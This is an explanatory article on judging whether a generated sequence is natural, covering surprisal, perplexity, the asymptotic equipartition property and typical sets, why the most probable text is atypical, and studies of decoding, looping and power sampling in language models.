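# Judging whether a whole generated sequence is natural: length normalization and the typical set

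## What is a naturalness score for a whole sequence, and why does every long sequence look improbable?

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. Combining these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence, email or book. A naturalness score is a single number computed from these probabilities and meant to show whether a sequence as a whole is ordinary. The score always depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, called the reference model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, built simple models from Shakespeare's plays and from 40 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, and the two sets of generated sentences had nothing in common. A model built from one source is close to useless for predicting the other, so the newspaper model would rate an ordinary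 line of Shakespeare as very strange.

People want a naturalness score for different purposes. Engineers protecting a system from garbled or manipulated inputs want to find the unusual ones without reading everything. Researchers want to compare generated texts or find out where a text came from. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2025) suggests using such a score to detect whether a given model wrote a text, and whether a text was in the model's training data. Developers may also want to keep an AI system close to ordinary behaviour by blocking or penalizing outputs that are too unusual under the reference model.

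Every long text has a tiny probability, even a routine email, so probability alone doesn't work as a naturalness score.

### From next-token probabilities to the probability of a text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one splits into several. At each step the model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. After "So long and thanks for", the example model in Jurafsky and Martin's draft textbook (2026) gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation.

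A token's surprisal, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability given what came before. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds 1 bit. In the example, "all" has a surprisal of 1.18 bits and "that" has 3.64.

Entropy is the average surprisal expected before the draw. It is the sum of each token's surprisal multiplied by its probability, which here is 0.44 × 1.18 + 0.33 × 1.60 + 0.15 × 2.74 + 0.08 × 3.64, or about 1.75 bits. The surprisal of the most probable token, "all", is well below that average, a difference that matters a lot for long texts.

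The step from tokens to whole texts uses the chain rule of probability. The joint probability of a sequence is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

p(y₁, y₂, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This factorization is exact for any probability distribution. We can't estimate the left-hand side by counting how often a text occurs, because most sentences don't appear anywhere on the web, but we can get every factor on the right from a language model.

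Jurafsky and Martin work through a short case with a bigram model, the kind that looks only at the previous word. Its probabilities come from questions that people put to the Berkeley Restaurant Project, an old dialogue system about places to eat. For "I want English food" the product is

0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.000031

The last factor, 0.68, is the probability that the sentence ends after "food". Without an end marker, the probabilities of all two-word sentences would sum to 1, as would those of all three-word sentences, and so on. The model would then define a separate distribution for each length instead of a single distribution over texts of all lengths.

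Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The five surprisals are about 2.0, 1.6, 9.8, 1.0 and 0.6 bits. They add up to roughly 15 bits, and nearly two thirds of that comes from the word "English". The total log-likelihood of the sentence is minus this sum, about −15. Software almost always uses such sums, because a product of many small factors soon becomes too small for the computer to represent.

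The logarithm compresses large differences in probability. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, its surprisal rises only from 6.6 to 10 bits, while the inverse of its probability rises from 100 to 1,000. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses the inverse probability for this reason, to find sharp spikes at individual tokens. For a whole sequence, surprisal is more useful because it can be added across tokens.

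### Why the probability is always tiny

"I want English food" is an ordinary request, but its probability is already only about one in 32,000. Its surprisal averages almost exactly 3 bits across its five tokens, counting the end marker.

At a round figure of 3 bits per token, the surprisals in an ordinary 500-token text, roughly a page, add up to 1,500 bits. The text's joint probability is therefore 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁵². A standard 64-bit floating-point number can't hold a positive value below about 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that multiplied the token probabilities directly would return zero.

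This text is ordinary. At 3 bits per token, each step is about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, and 500 such choices lead to 8⁵⁰⁰ different texts. The total probability of 1 is divided among all of them, so each text has a tiny probability. Similarly, any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸, yet every shuffle produces one of these orders.

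With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²³⁴⁹ possible sequences of 500 tokens. A program that picked one uniformly at random would produce any given sequence with a probability of about 10⁻²³⁴⁹. The ordinary page's probability of 10⁻⁴⁵² is nearly 10¹⁹⁰⁰ times higher.

When lengths differ, comparing total probabilities can also make gibberish look more natural than ordinary text. If five tokens of gibberish have a surprisal of 15 bits each, the total is 75 bits, which gives a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²³. This is vastly higher than the probability of the ordinary page, so any fixed cut-off low enough to accept the page would also accept the gibberish. A sequence's probability is therefore informative about naturalness only when compared with something else, such as the probability of another text of the same length or the surprisal expected under the model's own distributions.

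### When the text comes from somewhere else

The examples so far have used the same distribution to produce and score the tokens. In practice, the text often comes from a person or a different model. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal, under the reference model, of text from another source.

Jurafsky and Martin borrow an example from an older textbook, a race between eight horses. The first four horses have winning probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four have 1/64 each. The entropy of the race is 2 bits. A reference model that treats all eight horses as equally likely gives every result a surprisal of 3 bits, so its cross-entropy on this race is 3 bits. The extra bit measures how wrong the model is. Cross-entropy is never lower than the entropy of the source, and equals it when the model is perfect.

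Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token. You can read it as the number of equally likely options that would be as hard to predict. Take a language with only three words, "red", "green" and "blue". A model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on "red red red red blue", and on any other text. A second model gives "red" 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. Its perplexity on the same five words is only 1.89, because four of them are "red", which it gives a high probability, and only "blue" gets a low one.

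Researchers mostly use perplexity to compare models on the same text. On a test set of 1.5 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, Jurafsky and Martin report a perplexity of 962 for a model that uses no context, 170 for one that uses the previous word and 109 for one that uses the previous two. Lower is better here because the text is the same for all three models.

A naturalness score compares different texts under one fixed model, rather than different models on one text, so lower perplexity is not necessarily better. It is still widely read that way. *Mirostat* (2020), which introduced a method for controlling perplexity during generation, describes lower perplexity as a sign that the source and the model are closer together. This is right when several models score the same source, but it can fail when one model scores several sources, because a source that repeats a single predictable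 word will have a low cross-entropy without resembling the model.

### Two meanings of "natural"

"Natural" can mean that a text is a plausible draw from the reference model, or that readers find it natural. The scores measure the first directly, but they indicate the second only to the extent that readers' judgements follow the model's probabilities, which has to be tested by experiment.

The restaurant model illustrates the difference. By the same calculation as before, "I want Chinese food" has a probability of about 0.00019, six times that of "I want English food", though no reader would call either sentence strange. The gap reflects what diners in Berkeley were asking for. Jurafsky and Martin describe the higher probability the model gives to Chinese food than to English food as a fact about the culture more than about the language. Text drawn from a model can also seem unnatural to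 people. Mudireddy and colleagues found that very long texts drawn from Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, can be repetitive and ungrammatical.

Recent work often uses a score of the first kind while also being interested in the second. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) applies log-perplexity, which is the same as average surprisal, to generated speech and treats it as a measure of how natural a token sequence appears "under the model". The paper separates how the speech sounds from how plausible its content is, and uses the score to measure plausibility. *BLiSS 1.0* (2025), a benchmark about second-language learners, calls average surprisal a "plausibility score" and compares it across three versions of a sentence: the learner's original, a corrected one and an artificial one. Both uses seem reasonable as long as "plausible" is taken to mean plausible under the model.

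Even the first meaning has a difficulty, which researchers on image compression have explained more clearly than those who work on text. Matching a distribution is a property of a whole collection. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (2026) points out that under such a definition, asking whether one particular image is realistic makes no sense, yet people judge images one at a time. The paper therefore uses "critics", functions that assign a number to a single output or a batch of them. A score for a whole text is a critic in this sense.

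*What makes an image realistic?* (2024) places criteria for realism on a scale. At one end, the distribution of outputs must match the real one exactly. This is sufficient for perfect realism, but only an ideal observer with an endless stream of examples could check it. At the other end is weak typicality, which requires a sequence's average surprisal to be close to the entropy. This is only a necessary condition. For text, failing it is evidence that a passage was not drawn from the model, but a passage that meets it may still have something else wrong with it.

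### Three candidate scores

Write s₁, …, sₙ for the surprisals of the n tokens in a text, and h₁, …, hₙ for the entropies of the model's next-token distributions at the same steps. Three candidates for the score are then:

- Total log-likelihood: L = log₂ p(y₁, …, yₙ) = −(s₁ + … + sₙ)
- Average surprisal: A = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n
- Distance from expected surprisal: D = |A − (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n|

The first two carry the same information when the length is fixed, and researchers often compute both. *CIG* (2026), a study of deliberative dialogues, records the summed and the average surprisal of each utterance under Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. It also divides the average by the mean for utterances of the same length.

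The third, a typicality score, requires more of the model's output because the entropy at each step depends on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, not just the one that appeared. Mudireddy and colleagues build their analysis on the two quantities inside the bars. The sum h₁ + … + hₙ is the realized entropy of the text, and they call the set of sequences with a small D the typical set.

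The three-word language is small enough to work out all three scores by hand. The reference model gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and draws each word independently, so its entropy is 0.92 bits at every step.

| Text | Probability | L | A (bits) | D (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red red red red red | 0.33 | −1.61 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| red red red red blue | 0.041 | −4.61 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| red red red red blue, twice over | 0.0017 | −9.22 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
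| green blue green blue green | 0.00001 | −16.61 | 3.32 | 2.40 |

The green and blue text comes last on all three scores, but the order of the other texts differs. The ten-word text has a lower total log-likelihood than the five-word text it repeats, only because it is longer. The other two scores are the same for both. The all-red text is the most probable of the 243 possible five-word texts, eight times as probable as the one that ends in "blue", and it comes first on both L and A. It comes third on D because its average surprisal is lower than the average for this model's output.

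## What does a typical sequence look like, and why is the most probable one not typical?

In the three-word language, the all-red text was the most probable of its length, but its average surprisal was well below that of the text the model usually produces. The reason is easier to see with a biased coin, because the probability of a sequence of tosses depends only on how many heads it contains.

Suppose a coin lands heads three times out of four, and each toss is independent of the others. Heads then has a surprisal of 0.415 bits and tails has 2 bits. The entropy is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or 0.811 bits per toss. For 16 tosses, the probabilities are:

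| Heads | Probability of each sequence | Number of sequences | Probability of all of them together | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.0% | 1 | 1.0% | 0.415 |
| 14 | 0.11% | 120 | 13.4% | 0.613 |
| 12 | 0.012% | 1,820 | 22.5% | 0.811 |
| 10 | 0.0014% | 8,008 | 11.0% | 1.009 |
| 8 | 0.00015% | 12,870 | 2.0% | 1.208 |
| 0 | 0.00000002% | 1 | 0.00000002% | 2.000 |

If a coin lands heads with probability 3/4, the mode, or single most probable sequence, of 16 tosses is all heads. Changing a head to a tail divides the probability by 3, so any particular sequence with four tails is 81 times less probable. But 1,820 sequences have four tails and only one has none, so getting four tails in any order is about 22 times as probable as getting all heads. The most probable number of heads is 12.

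### The law of large numbers, applied to surprisal

The asymptotic equipartition property (AEP) is the general law behind the table. For a source that makes independent draws from a distribution with entropy H, it says that

−(1/n) log₂ p(X₁, …, Xₙ) → H as n grows

The left-hand side is the average surprisal of a random sequence of length n. The arrow means that, for any margin ε > 0, the probability that this average differs from H by more than ε goes to zero as n grows.

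The surprisal of a toss is a random number, equal to 0.415 with probability 3/4 and to 2 with probability 1/4. The surprisal of the whole sequence is the sum of n independent draws of this number. By the law of large numbers, the average of these draws approaches the expected surprisal of a toss as n grows, which is by definition the entropy.

Chebyshev's inequality gives an upper bound on the probability that the average surprisal per toss differs from H by more than ε. The bound is σ²/(nε²), where n is the number of tosses and σ² is the variance of a single toss's surprisal. For this coin σ² is 0.471, so with 1,000 tosses and a margin of 0.1 bits the bound is 4.7%, though the actual probability is about four in a million.

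Claude Shannon stated the result in 1948, in the paper that founded information theory, and *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) names it after him. Independent draws describe language poorly, because each word depends on the words before it. Brockway McMillan in 1953 and Leo Breiman in 1957 extended the result to stationary ergodic sources, which allow such dependence as long as the source's statistics don't change over time and one long sample is enough to reveal them. A language model doesn't have to meet either condition.

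### The typical set

The typical set for length n and margin ε contains every sequence whose average surprisal is within ε of the entropy:

|−(1/n) log₂ p(x₁, …, xₙ) − H| ≤ ε

By the AEP, the typical set holds nearly all the probability once n is large. With a margin of 0.1 bits and 16 tosses, it contains the sequences with 11, 12 or 13 heads, which have a total probability of 61%. At 100 tosses, it contains the sequences with 69 to 81 heads, which have about 87% of the probability. At 1,000 tosses, it contains those with 687 to 813 heads, and only four draws in a million fall outside it.

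The typical set also has about 2^(nH) members. Each member has a probability of at least 2^(−n(H+ε)), and the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(n(H+ε)) members. Each also has a probability of at most 2^(−n(H−ε)), and the probabilities add up to nearly 1, so there are nearly 2^(n(H−ε)) members or more. For 1,000 tosses and the same margin, between 2⁷¹¹ and 2⁹¹¹ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences are typical. That is fewer than one in 10²⁶, but a random run of tosses is almost certain to be typical.

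This is the basis of data compression. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (2026), a tutorial on sources like this coin, explains that a code needs to number only the typical sequences, which takes about nH bits per sequence. A record of 1,000 tosses therefore fits in roughly 811 bits instead of 1,000.

"Equipartition" means equal division, but the members of a typical set have similar probabilities only in the sense that their log probabilities, divided by length, are close. A sequence with 760 heads is 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) times as probable as one with 740, yet both are well within the typical set because that factor changes the average surprisal by only 0.03 bits per toss.

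### Why the mode gets less typical with length

With 1,000 tosses, all heads has a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁵. Any particular sequence with 750 heads, which is a typical result, has a probability of about 10⁻²⁴⁴, so all heads is more probable by a factor of around 10¹¹⁹. But a machine that had made a trillion runs of 1,000 tosses every second since the Big Bang would have had only about one chance in 10⁹⁵ of producing all heads even once.

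The average surprisal of all heads is 0.415 bits at any length, so it is always 0.396 bits below the entropy. The spread of ordinary samples around the entropy does change, because averages over more tosses vary less. A single toss's surprisal has a standard deviation of 0.686 bits, and the average over n tosses has a standard deviation of 0.686/√n. Measured in these units, the deviation of all heads is

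(0.415 − 0.811) / (0.686/√n) = −0.577 × √n

This comes to −2.3 at 16 tosses, −5.8 at 100 and −18 at 1,000. Getting all heads is unusual but not shocking in 16 tosses, and practically impossible in 1,000.

The argument has exceptions. The mode may be common when sequences are short or the source has very low entropy. All heads comes up in 32% of runs of four tosses. If the coin instead lands heads 99% of the time, all heads comes up in 85% of runs of 16 tosses. This coin's mode is also only 0.066 bits per toss below the entropy, so it belongs to the typical set with a margin of 0.1 bits at every length. Its standardized deviation grows slowly, reaching only −3.2 at 1,000 tosses. Whether a mode counts as typical can therefore depend on the margin.

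In the extreme case of a fair coin, every sequence has a surprisal of exactly 1 bit per toss, which equals the entropy, so every sequence is both a mode and typical. A run of 1,000 heads would make most people suspect a trick, but by this definition it is as typical as any other sequence of that length.

Continuous quantities behave similarly. A standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, has its highest density at the origin, however many dimensions it has. In K dimensions, the density at distance r from the origin is (2π)^(−K/2) × exp(−r²/2). Dieleman (2020), in *typicality addendum*, shows that this equals the density corresponding to the entropy, (2πe)^(−K/2), when r² = K. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a thin shell about √K from the mode. With 100 dimensions, around 84% of them are between 9 and 11 units from the origin, and only about 0.2% are within 8. The density falls with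 distance, but the available volume grows much faster. *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) explains that sampling algorithms for such distributions therefore have to move around the shell rather than through the centre.

### Is atypical text bad text?

All heads is an atypical result, but there is nothing wrong with it. The AEP describes how often a sequence will turn up, which has no direct bearing on whether anyone would want it. Random draws miss the mode for the reason just given. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical introduction to these systems, gives a separate reason not to want the mode, which is that text that is as predictable as possible carries almost no information and in practice is flat and repetitive. This second reason is a claim about language, so it needs evidence from actual text.

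The best-known evidence comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, to continue the openings of web documents, and analysed 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens. They compared several ways of choosing the tokens:

- Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step.
- Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, here 16, extends each of them by a token and retains the 16 most probable results.
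- Pure sampling draws each token from the model's full distribution.
- Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, draws only from the smallest set of tokens that has a chosen share of the probability, here 95%.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Average surprisal (bits) | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 12.38 | 3.63 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.58 | 73.66% |
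| Beam search | 1.48 | 0.57 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 4.51 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 3.71 | 0.36% |

A loop here means a phrase of at least two tokens that occurs three or more times in a row at the end of the passage. In one example, beam search continued a story about unicorns by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Loops have low surprisal because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, an effect Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2.

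Text written by people was far less probable than text from beam search, so the search wasn't missing good text that had the highest probability. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that the gap is a property of language itself, because people avoid stating the obvious and so don't choose each word to be as predictable as possible. If they are right, a better model trained in the usual way would still give its highest probabilities to dull text.

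Beam search produced slightly more probable text per token than greedy decoding, with less than half as many loops, so these figures don't show that quality simply falls as probability rises. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most probable sequence. That sequence can be the empty string, which is why GPT-2 often stopped immediately with wide beams.

The results for pure sampling show that a typical sequence isn't necessarily a good one. Pure sampling produces the sequences that a typical set describes, and Holtzman and colleagues found them the hardest to understand of all. One passage about stranded whales invented a word, "umidauda", apparently for a species. The researchers attribute such failures to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but together receive too much probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language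 Models* uses a round figure of 3% for the total probability of implausible tokens at each step. At that rate, a 500-token text will contain about 15 of them on average and almost certainly at least one.

Human text had 0.9 bits less surprisal per token than GPT-2's own samples. GPT-2 therefore gave human text a higher probability than its own typical text, though a much lower one than a repetitive loop. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, discuss why anyone would need a special method to generate typical text when sampling from a model already draws from its typical set. They answer that the model's typical set differs from that of human language, and they cite a bound under which even a small error per token allows a large mismatch in entropy over a long text.

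### When the mode is the better text

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a thought experiment in which the typical sequences are not the good ones. The distribution consists of all the good 100-word stories, equally likely, with each word misspelled with probability 1/10. A model that learns this distribution perfectly will produce stories with ten spelling mistakes on average, and a story without any only about once in 38,000 draws. Readers would prefer the stories without mistakes, which are atypical but are also the most probable individual stories, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. Correct spelling corresponds to heads in the biased coin example.

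The same paper shows that the mode can be a bad answer even in a model with no errors. Suppose a request has N equally probable good answers, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad answers instead. A bad answer can be more probable than any good one because the bad examples are spread over only ten texts. It becomes the mode once the fraction of bad examples exceeds 1/(1 + N/10). That threshold is a third for a simple sentence with 20 good translations, but about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ for a scientific abstract that could be written in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. For the abstract, one bad example in a trillion would be more than enough, although someone sampling from the model would see a bad answer only once in a trillion draws.

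A few stock failures in the training data, such as copying the input, make the mode (the most probable sequence) a bad output but barely affect samples. Misspellings, stray words and other mistakes that can take countless forms show up in samples instead, and the mode is free of them. I expect both kinds of noise in any large collection of web text.

Yoshida and colleagues then looked at the modes of real models. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so an exact search can abandon any partial text that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. For many inputs, the overall mode was an empty text. The researchers therefore searched for the most probable text at fixed lengths of up to 12 tokens, using a Chinese-to-English translation model and a version of GPT-2 tuned on short stories.

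These modes were nearly always good when the length allowed a full sentence. For a headline about an attack in Thailand, the best four-token translation was "Four people died", and the best 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." In an automatic comparison with human translations, the six-token modes scored 27.7 on average and the 12-token modes scored 47.9. All 30 story endings from a random sample of inputs were grammatical and relevant, and none was repetitive.

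But twelve tokens is short, and a mode is least atypical in short sequences. With the biased coin, the surprisal of all heads in 12 tosses is only 2.0 standard deviations below the expected value. For longer translations, Yoshida and colleagues had to use an approximate search, in which a second model steered the beam towards a chosen length. With a beam of five and the length set to that of the human translation, this search found a more probable text than ordinary beam search in 62.5% of cases. Its translations, about a sentence long, also had a higher average quality score, 63.9 against 59.9.

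Fixing the length doesn't remove every bad mode. For LLaMA-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, the mode was often a repeat of the prompt, which can be as long as a proper answer. When the mode wasn't empty, the prompt usually asked for a single fact. This fits the argument about stock failures, because the probability for a factual question is split among only a few good answers. Nobody appears to have published an exact search for the modes of a current frontier model.

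### Later evidence on loops and high-probability answers

Newer models still loop, but research since 2019 points to causes other than high probability. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between repetitive output and repetition in the training data. When they reduced the models' attention to repeated words during training, the loops became much rarer.

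In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperature, a setting that shifts probability towards the most likely tokens at each step. Within one family, the smallest model looped in 76% of responses and the largest in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in 4%.

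A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. In one mechanism they describe, suppose the teacher takes a useful step with probability 0.7 and goes back over old ground with probability 0.3. A student that can't distinguish the useful step from four others will split the 0.7 among all five, giving each 0.14. This learning error makes going back the student's most probable choice, so greedy decoding will select it every time. Developers usually deal with the problem by adding randomness, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that they advise temperatures of about 0.6 to 1. Pipis and colleagues regard this as a stopgap, since the errors remain and the responses stay longer than necessary.

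Other work deliberately seeks answers that are more probable than typical ones. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the probability of each whole sequence to a power α greater than 1 and sample from the result, which they call the power distribution. With α = 2, the biased coin becomes one that lands heads 90% of the time. A run of 1,000 tosses would then have about 900 heads, which is 11 standard deviations above the original coin's average. Samples from a power distribution can therefore be very atypical of the original model.

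For a coin, sharpening each toss has the same effect as sharpening the whole sequence, but for a language model the two differ. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, one opening token leads to a single continuation with probability 0.44, and another leads to two continuations with probability 0.28 each. Sharpening token by token with α = 2 gives the openings weights of 0.44² and 0.56², which favours the second. Sharpening whole sequences gives them weights of 0.44² and 0.28² + 0.28², which favours the first, the one that begins the most probable sequence. Lowering the temperature sharpens token by token, so evidence that it causes loops is not necessarily evidence against probable sequences.

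Computing the power distribution exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so the method approximates it. It generates a text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours higher probability. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning, the usual way of training models to reason, and it did better on a set of programming tasks. The models were small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

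Follow-up studies have been more cautious. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that correct responses tend to have higher likelihoods, but that the gain from selecting for likelihood depends on the model and the task. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes cases where power sampling puts more probability on correct answers and still does worse. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely than the samplers do, but the gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They conclude that the samplers help mainly by finding sequences to which the original model already assigns high probability.

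## Do real language models obey this law?

Mudireddy and colleagues illustrate the asymptotic equipartition property for dependent tokens with a two-token model that repeats the previous token with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. The entropy is 0.47 bits at every step. Long samples switch about once in ten tokens, and their average surprisal is close to 0.47 bits. The mode never switches and averages 0.15 bits of surprisal per token, while a text that switches every time averages 3.32.

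The law holds here because the model is equally uncertain at every step. A real language model's uncertainty changes from token to token, depending on the preceding text.

### Why generated text breaks the classical assumptions

The classical law needs a stationary and ergodic source, one whose statistics stay the same throughout and can be learned from any one long sample. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes language model generation as "neither stationary nor ergodic".

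The next-token distribution depends on the prompt and on everything written since, so generation isn't stationary. For example, few tokens are plausible after "Yours" at the end of a letter, while many are plausible in the first sentence of a story.

A language model is also not ergodic, because an early choice can commit it for the rest of the text. Suppose a model writes a story half the time, at 3 bits per token, and a standard contract the other half, at 1 bit per token. The expected surprisal over all its texts is 2 bits per token, but no long text comes near that figure. Under the classical definition, with a margin of half a bit around 2, practically everything this model writes would be atypical.

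Real texts also end when the model draws an end marker, whereas the law describes what happens as the length grows without limit. In their theory, Yang and colleagues treat a finished text as if it continued with more end markers, each with probability 1. These markers have zero surprisal, so they don't change the text's probability, but counting them in the length would move every text's average surprisal towards zero. For actual measurements, the researchers therefore divide by the length at which the text ended. Because real texts are finite, the law is useful only if it comes with some guarantee for finite lengths.

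### The version for language models

Mudireddy and colleagues replace the constant in the classical law with the text's own average realized entropy. With surprisals s₁, …, sₙ and next-token entropies h₁, …, hₙ, the theorem says that for text sampled from the model itself and any margin ε > 0,

P( |(s₁ + … + sₙ)/n − (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n| > ε ) → 0 as n grows

This version holds for the model that writes stories and contracts. Its stories have an average surprisal near 3 bits and an average realized entropy of 3 bits. Its contracts have 1 bit of each, so both kinds of text are typical.

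The average realized entropy differs from one text to the next, unlike the entropy rate, which is a single number for a whole source. The realized entropy, averaged over all the texts of length n that a model might write, equals the entropy of the model's distribution over whole texts. Computing that entropy directly would require summing over every possible text, but computing the realized entropy of one text requires only the distributions the model produced at each step.

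The new law is weaker than the old one because typical texts of the same length no longer have similar probabilities, even in the loose sense that applied to the coin. A typical story of 500 tokens has a probability of about 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰, while a typical contract of the same length has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. *Rethinking Probability-Based Reinforcement Learning from Posterior Concentration* (Kao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls the result an "un-equipartition property".

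Kao and colleagues then assume that long texts of equal length from the same prompt have similar average surprisals, citing measurements by Yang and colleagues. The theorem implies this only if the texts also have similar realized entropies. That may be a reasonable assumption for answers to a narrow question, but it is false for the stories and contracts.

Kao and colleagues credit the theorem to "Bell et al. (2024)", which is the same preprint as the one by Mudireddy and colleagues. The two citations share a title and preprint number, but the list of authors changed between versions. The University of Iowa's record dates the preprint to 22 May 2024, names only Mudumbai and Bell, and lists it as not peer reviewed. Yang and colleagues include a simplified proof in their own paper, which was peer reviewed.

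### Why the deviations cancel out

To prove this, let dₜ = sₜ − hₜ, where sₜ is the surprisal of the token the model drew at step t and hₜ is the entropy at that step. Entropy is by definition the expected surprisal of the draw, so dₜ is zero on average, whatever the text so far. A text about contracts and a text about dragons have different entropies, but dₜ averages zero in both.

We still need to show that the deviations don't accumulate. The variance of their sum consists of the expected squares dₜ² and the expected products dᵢdⱼ for pairs of different steps. If i comes before j, dᵢ is already fixed just before the draw at step j, and dⱼ still averages zero, so their product averages zero too. This leaves only the squares, so the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances, as for independent draws.

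If no surprisal can exceed L bits, each step contributes at most L² to the variance. The variance of the average deviation is then at most L²/n, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

P( |average surprisal − average realized entropy| > ε ) ≤ L²/(nε²)

The right-hand side goes to zero as n grows, which proves the theorem. Mathematicians call these deviations martingale differences, and knew that they average out long before language models existed. Mudireddy and colleagues add the application to perplexity.

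The theorem's only real condition is the limit L, which requires every token the model can produce to have a probability above some floor. Mudireddy and colleagues suggest 10⁻¹⁰ as an example, which makes L about 33 bits, and they consider the condition easy for practical models to meet. The condition also matters little because extremely improbable tokens almost never occur. A token with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ adds only about 10⁻⁷ to the variance at its step.

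The bound is very loose. With L at 33 bits, a text needs about 2.2 million tokens before the inequality guarantees, with 95% confidence, that its average surprisal is within 0.1 bits of its average realized entropy.

For their experiments, Mudireddy and colleagues therefore use a tighter measure of spread, which they compute from the text being scored. If vₜ is the variance of the surprisal at step t under the model's distribution, the measure is

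λ = √(v₁ + … + vₙ) / n

If a text has 1,000 tokens and each step's surprisal has a standard deviation of 2 bits, λ is about 0.063 bits. The paper applies Chebyshev's inequality again to conclude that the probability of the average surprisal differing from the average realized entropy by more than αλ is at most 1/α². At most a quarter of texts would therefore differ by more than 2λ, and at most a ninth by more than 3λ.

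This second bound rests on an informal argument, in which an imaginary model draws every token independently from the distributions recorded along the text. In a real model λ is random, because the draws that produce a deviation also decide which distributions come next, and this can break the bound. For example, a model could toss the biased coin until the deviation exceeds 2λ and then repeat a single token forever. Once it starts repeating, neither the total deviation nor the total variance changes, so the text stays more than 2λ away. Given enough tosses, nearly all its texts will end up that far away, although the bound allows at most a quarter. Only the loose bound is proven, but λ is probably a good guide in practice because no real model is likely to behave this way.

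### Texts from the model and texts from elsewhere

Mudireddy and colleagues tested the law on GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They generated texts of 512 tokens with GPT-2 and of 1,024 or 10,240 tokens with Llama, and recorded the next-token distribution at every step. In all the cases they present, the average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations (2λ) of the average realized entropy. These cases include the long Llama texts, some of which had degenerated into repetition. They ran a few hundred experiments but show only a selection, including a series with consecutive random seeds to demonstrate that they hadn't picked the best results.

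*Experimental Studies Demonstrating the Application of Asymptotic Equipartition Properties to Generative AI* (Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll, 2026), a later project report from the same university, covers a much larger set of 583 texts from Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma models, some longer than 15,000 tokens. It reports that long texts consistently settled within two standard deviations, but gives no count of exceptions. If the deviations roughly follow a bell curve, about 27 of the 583 texts should have finished outside that range by chance. The agreement is still good evidence that the software computes what the theorem describes. For text that a model has sampled from its own distributions, the theorem is a mathematical fact, and an experiment can only show how quickly the averages converge.

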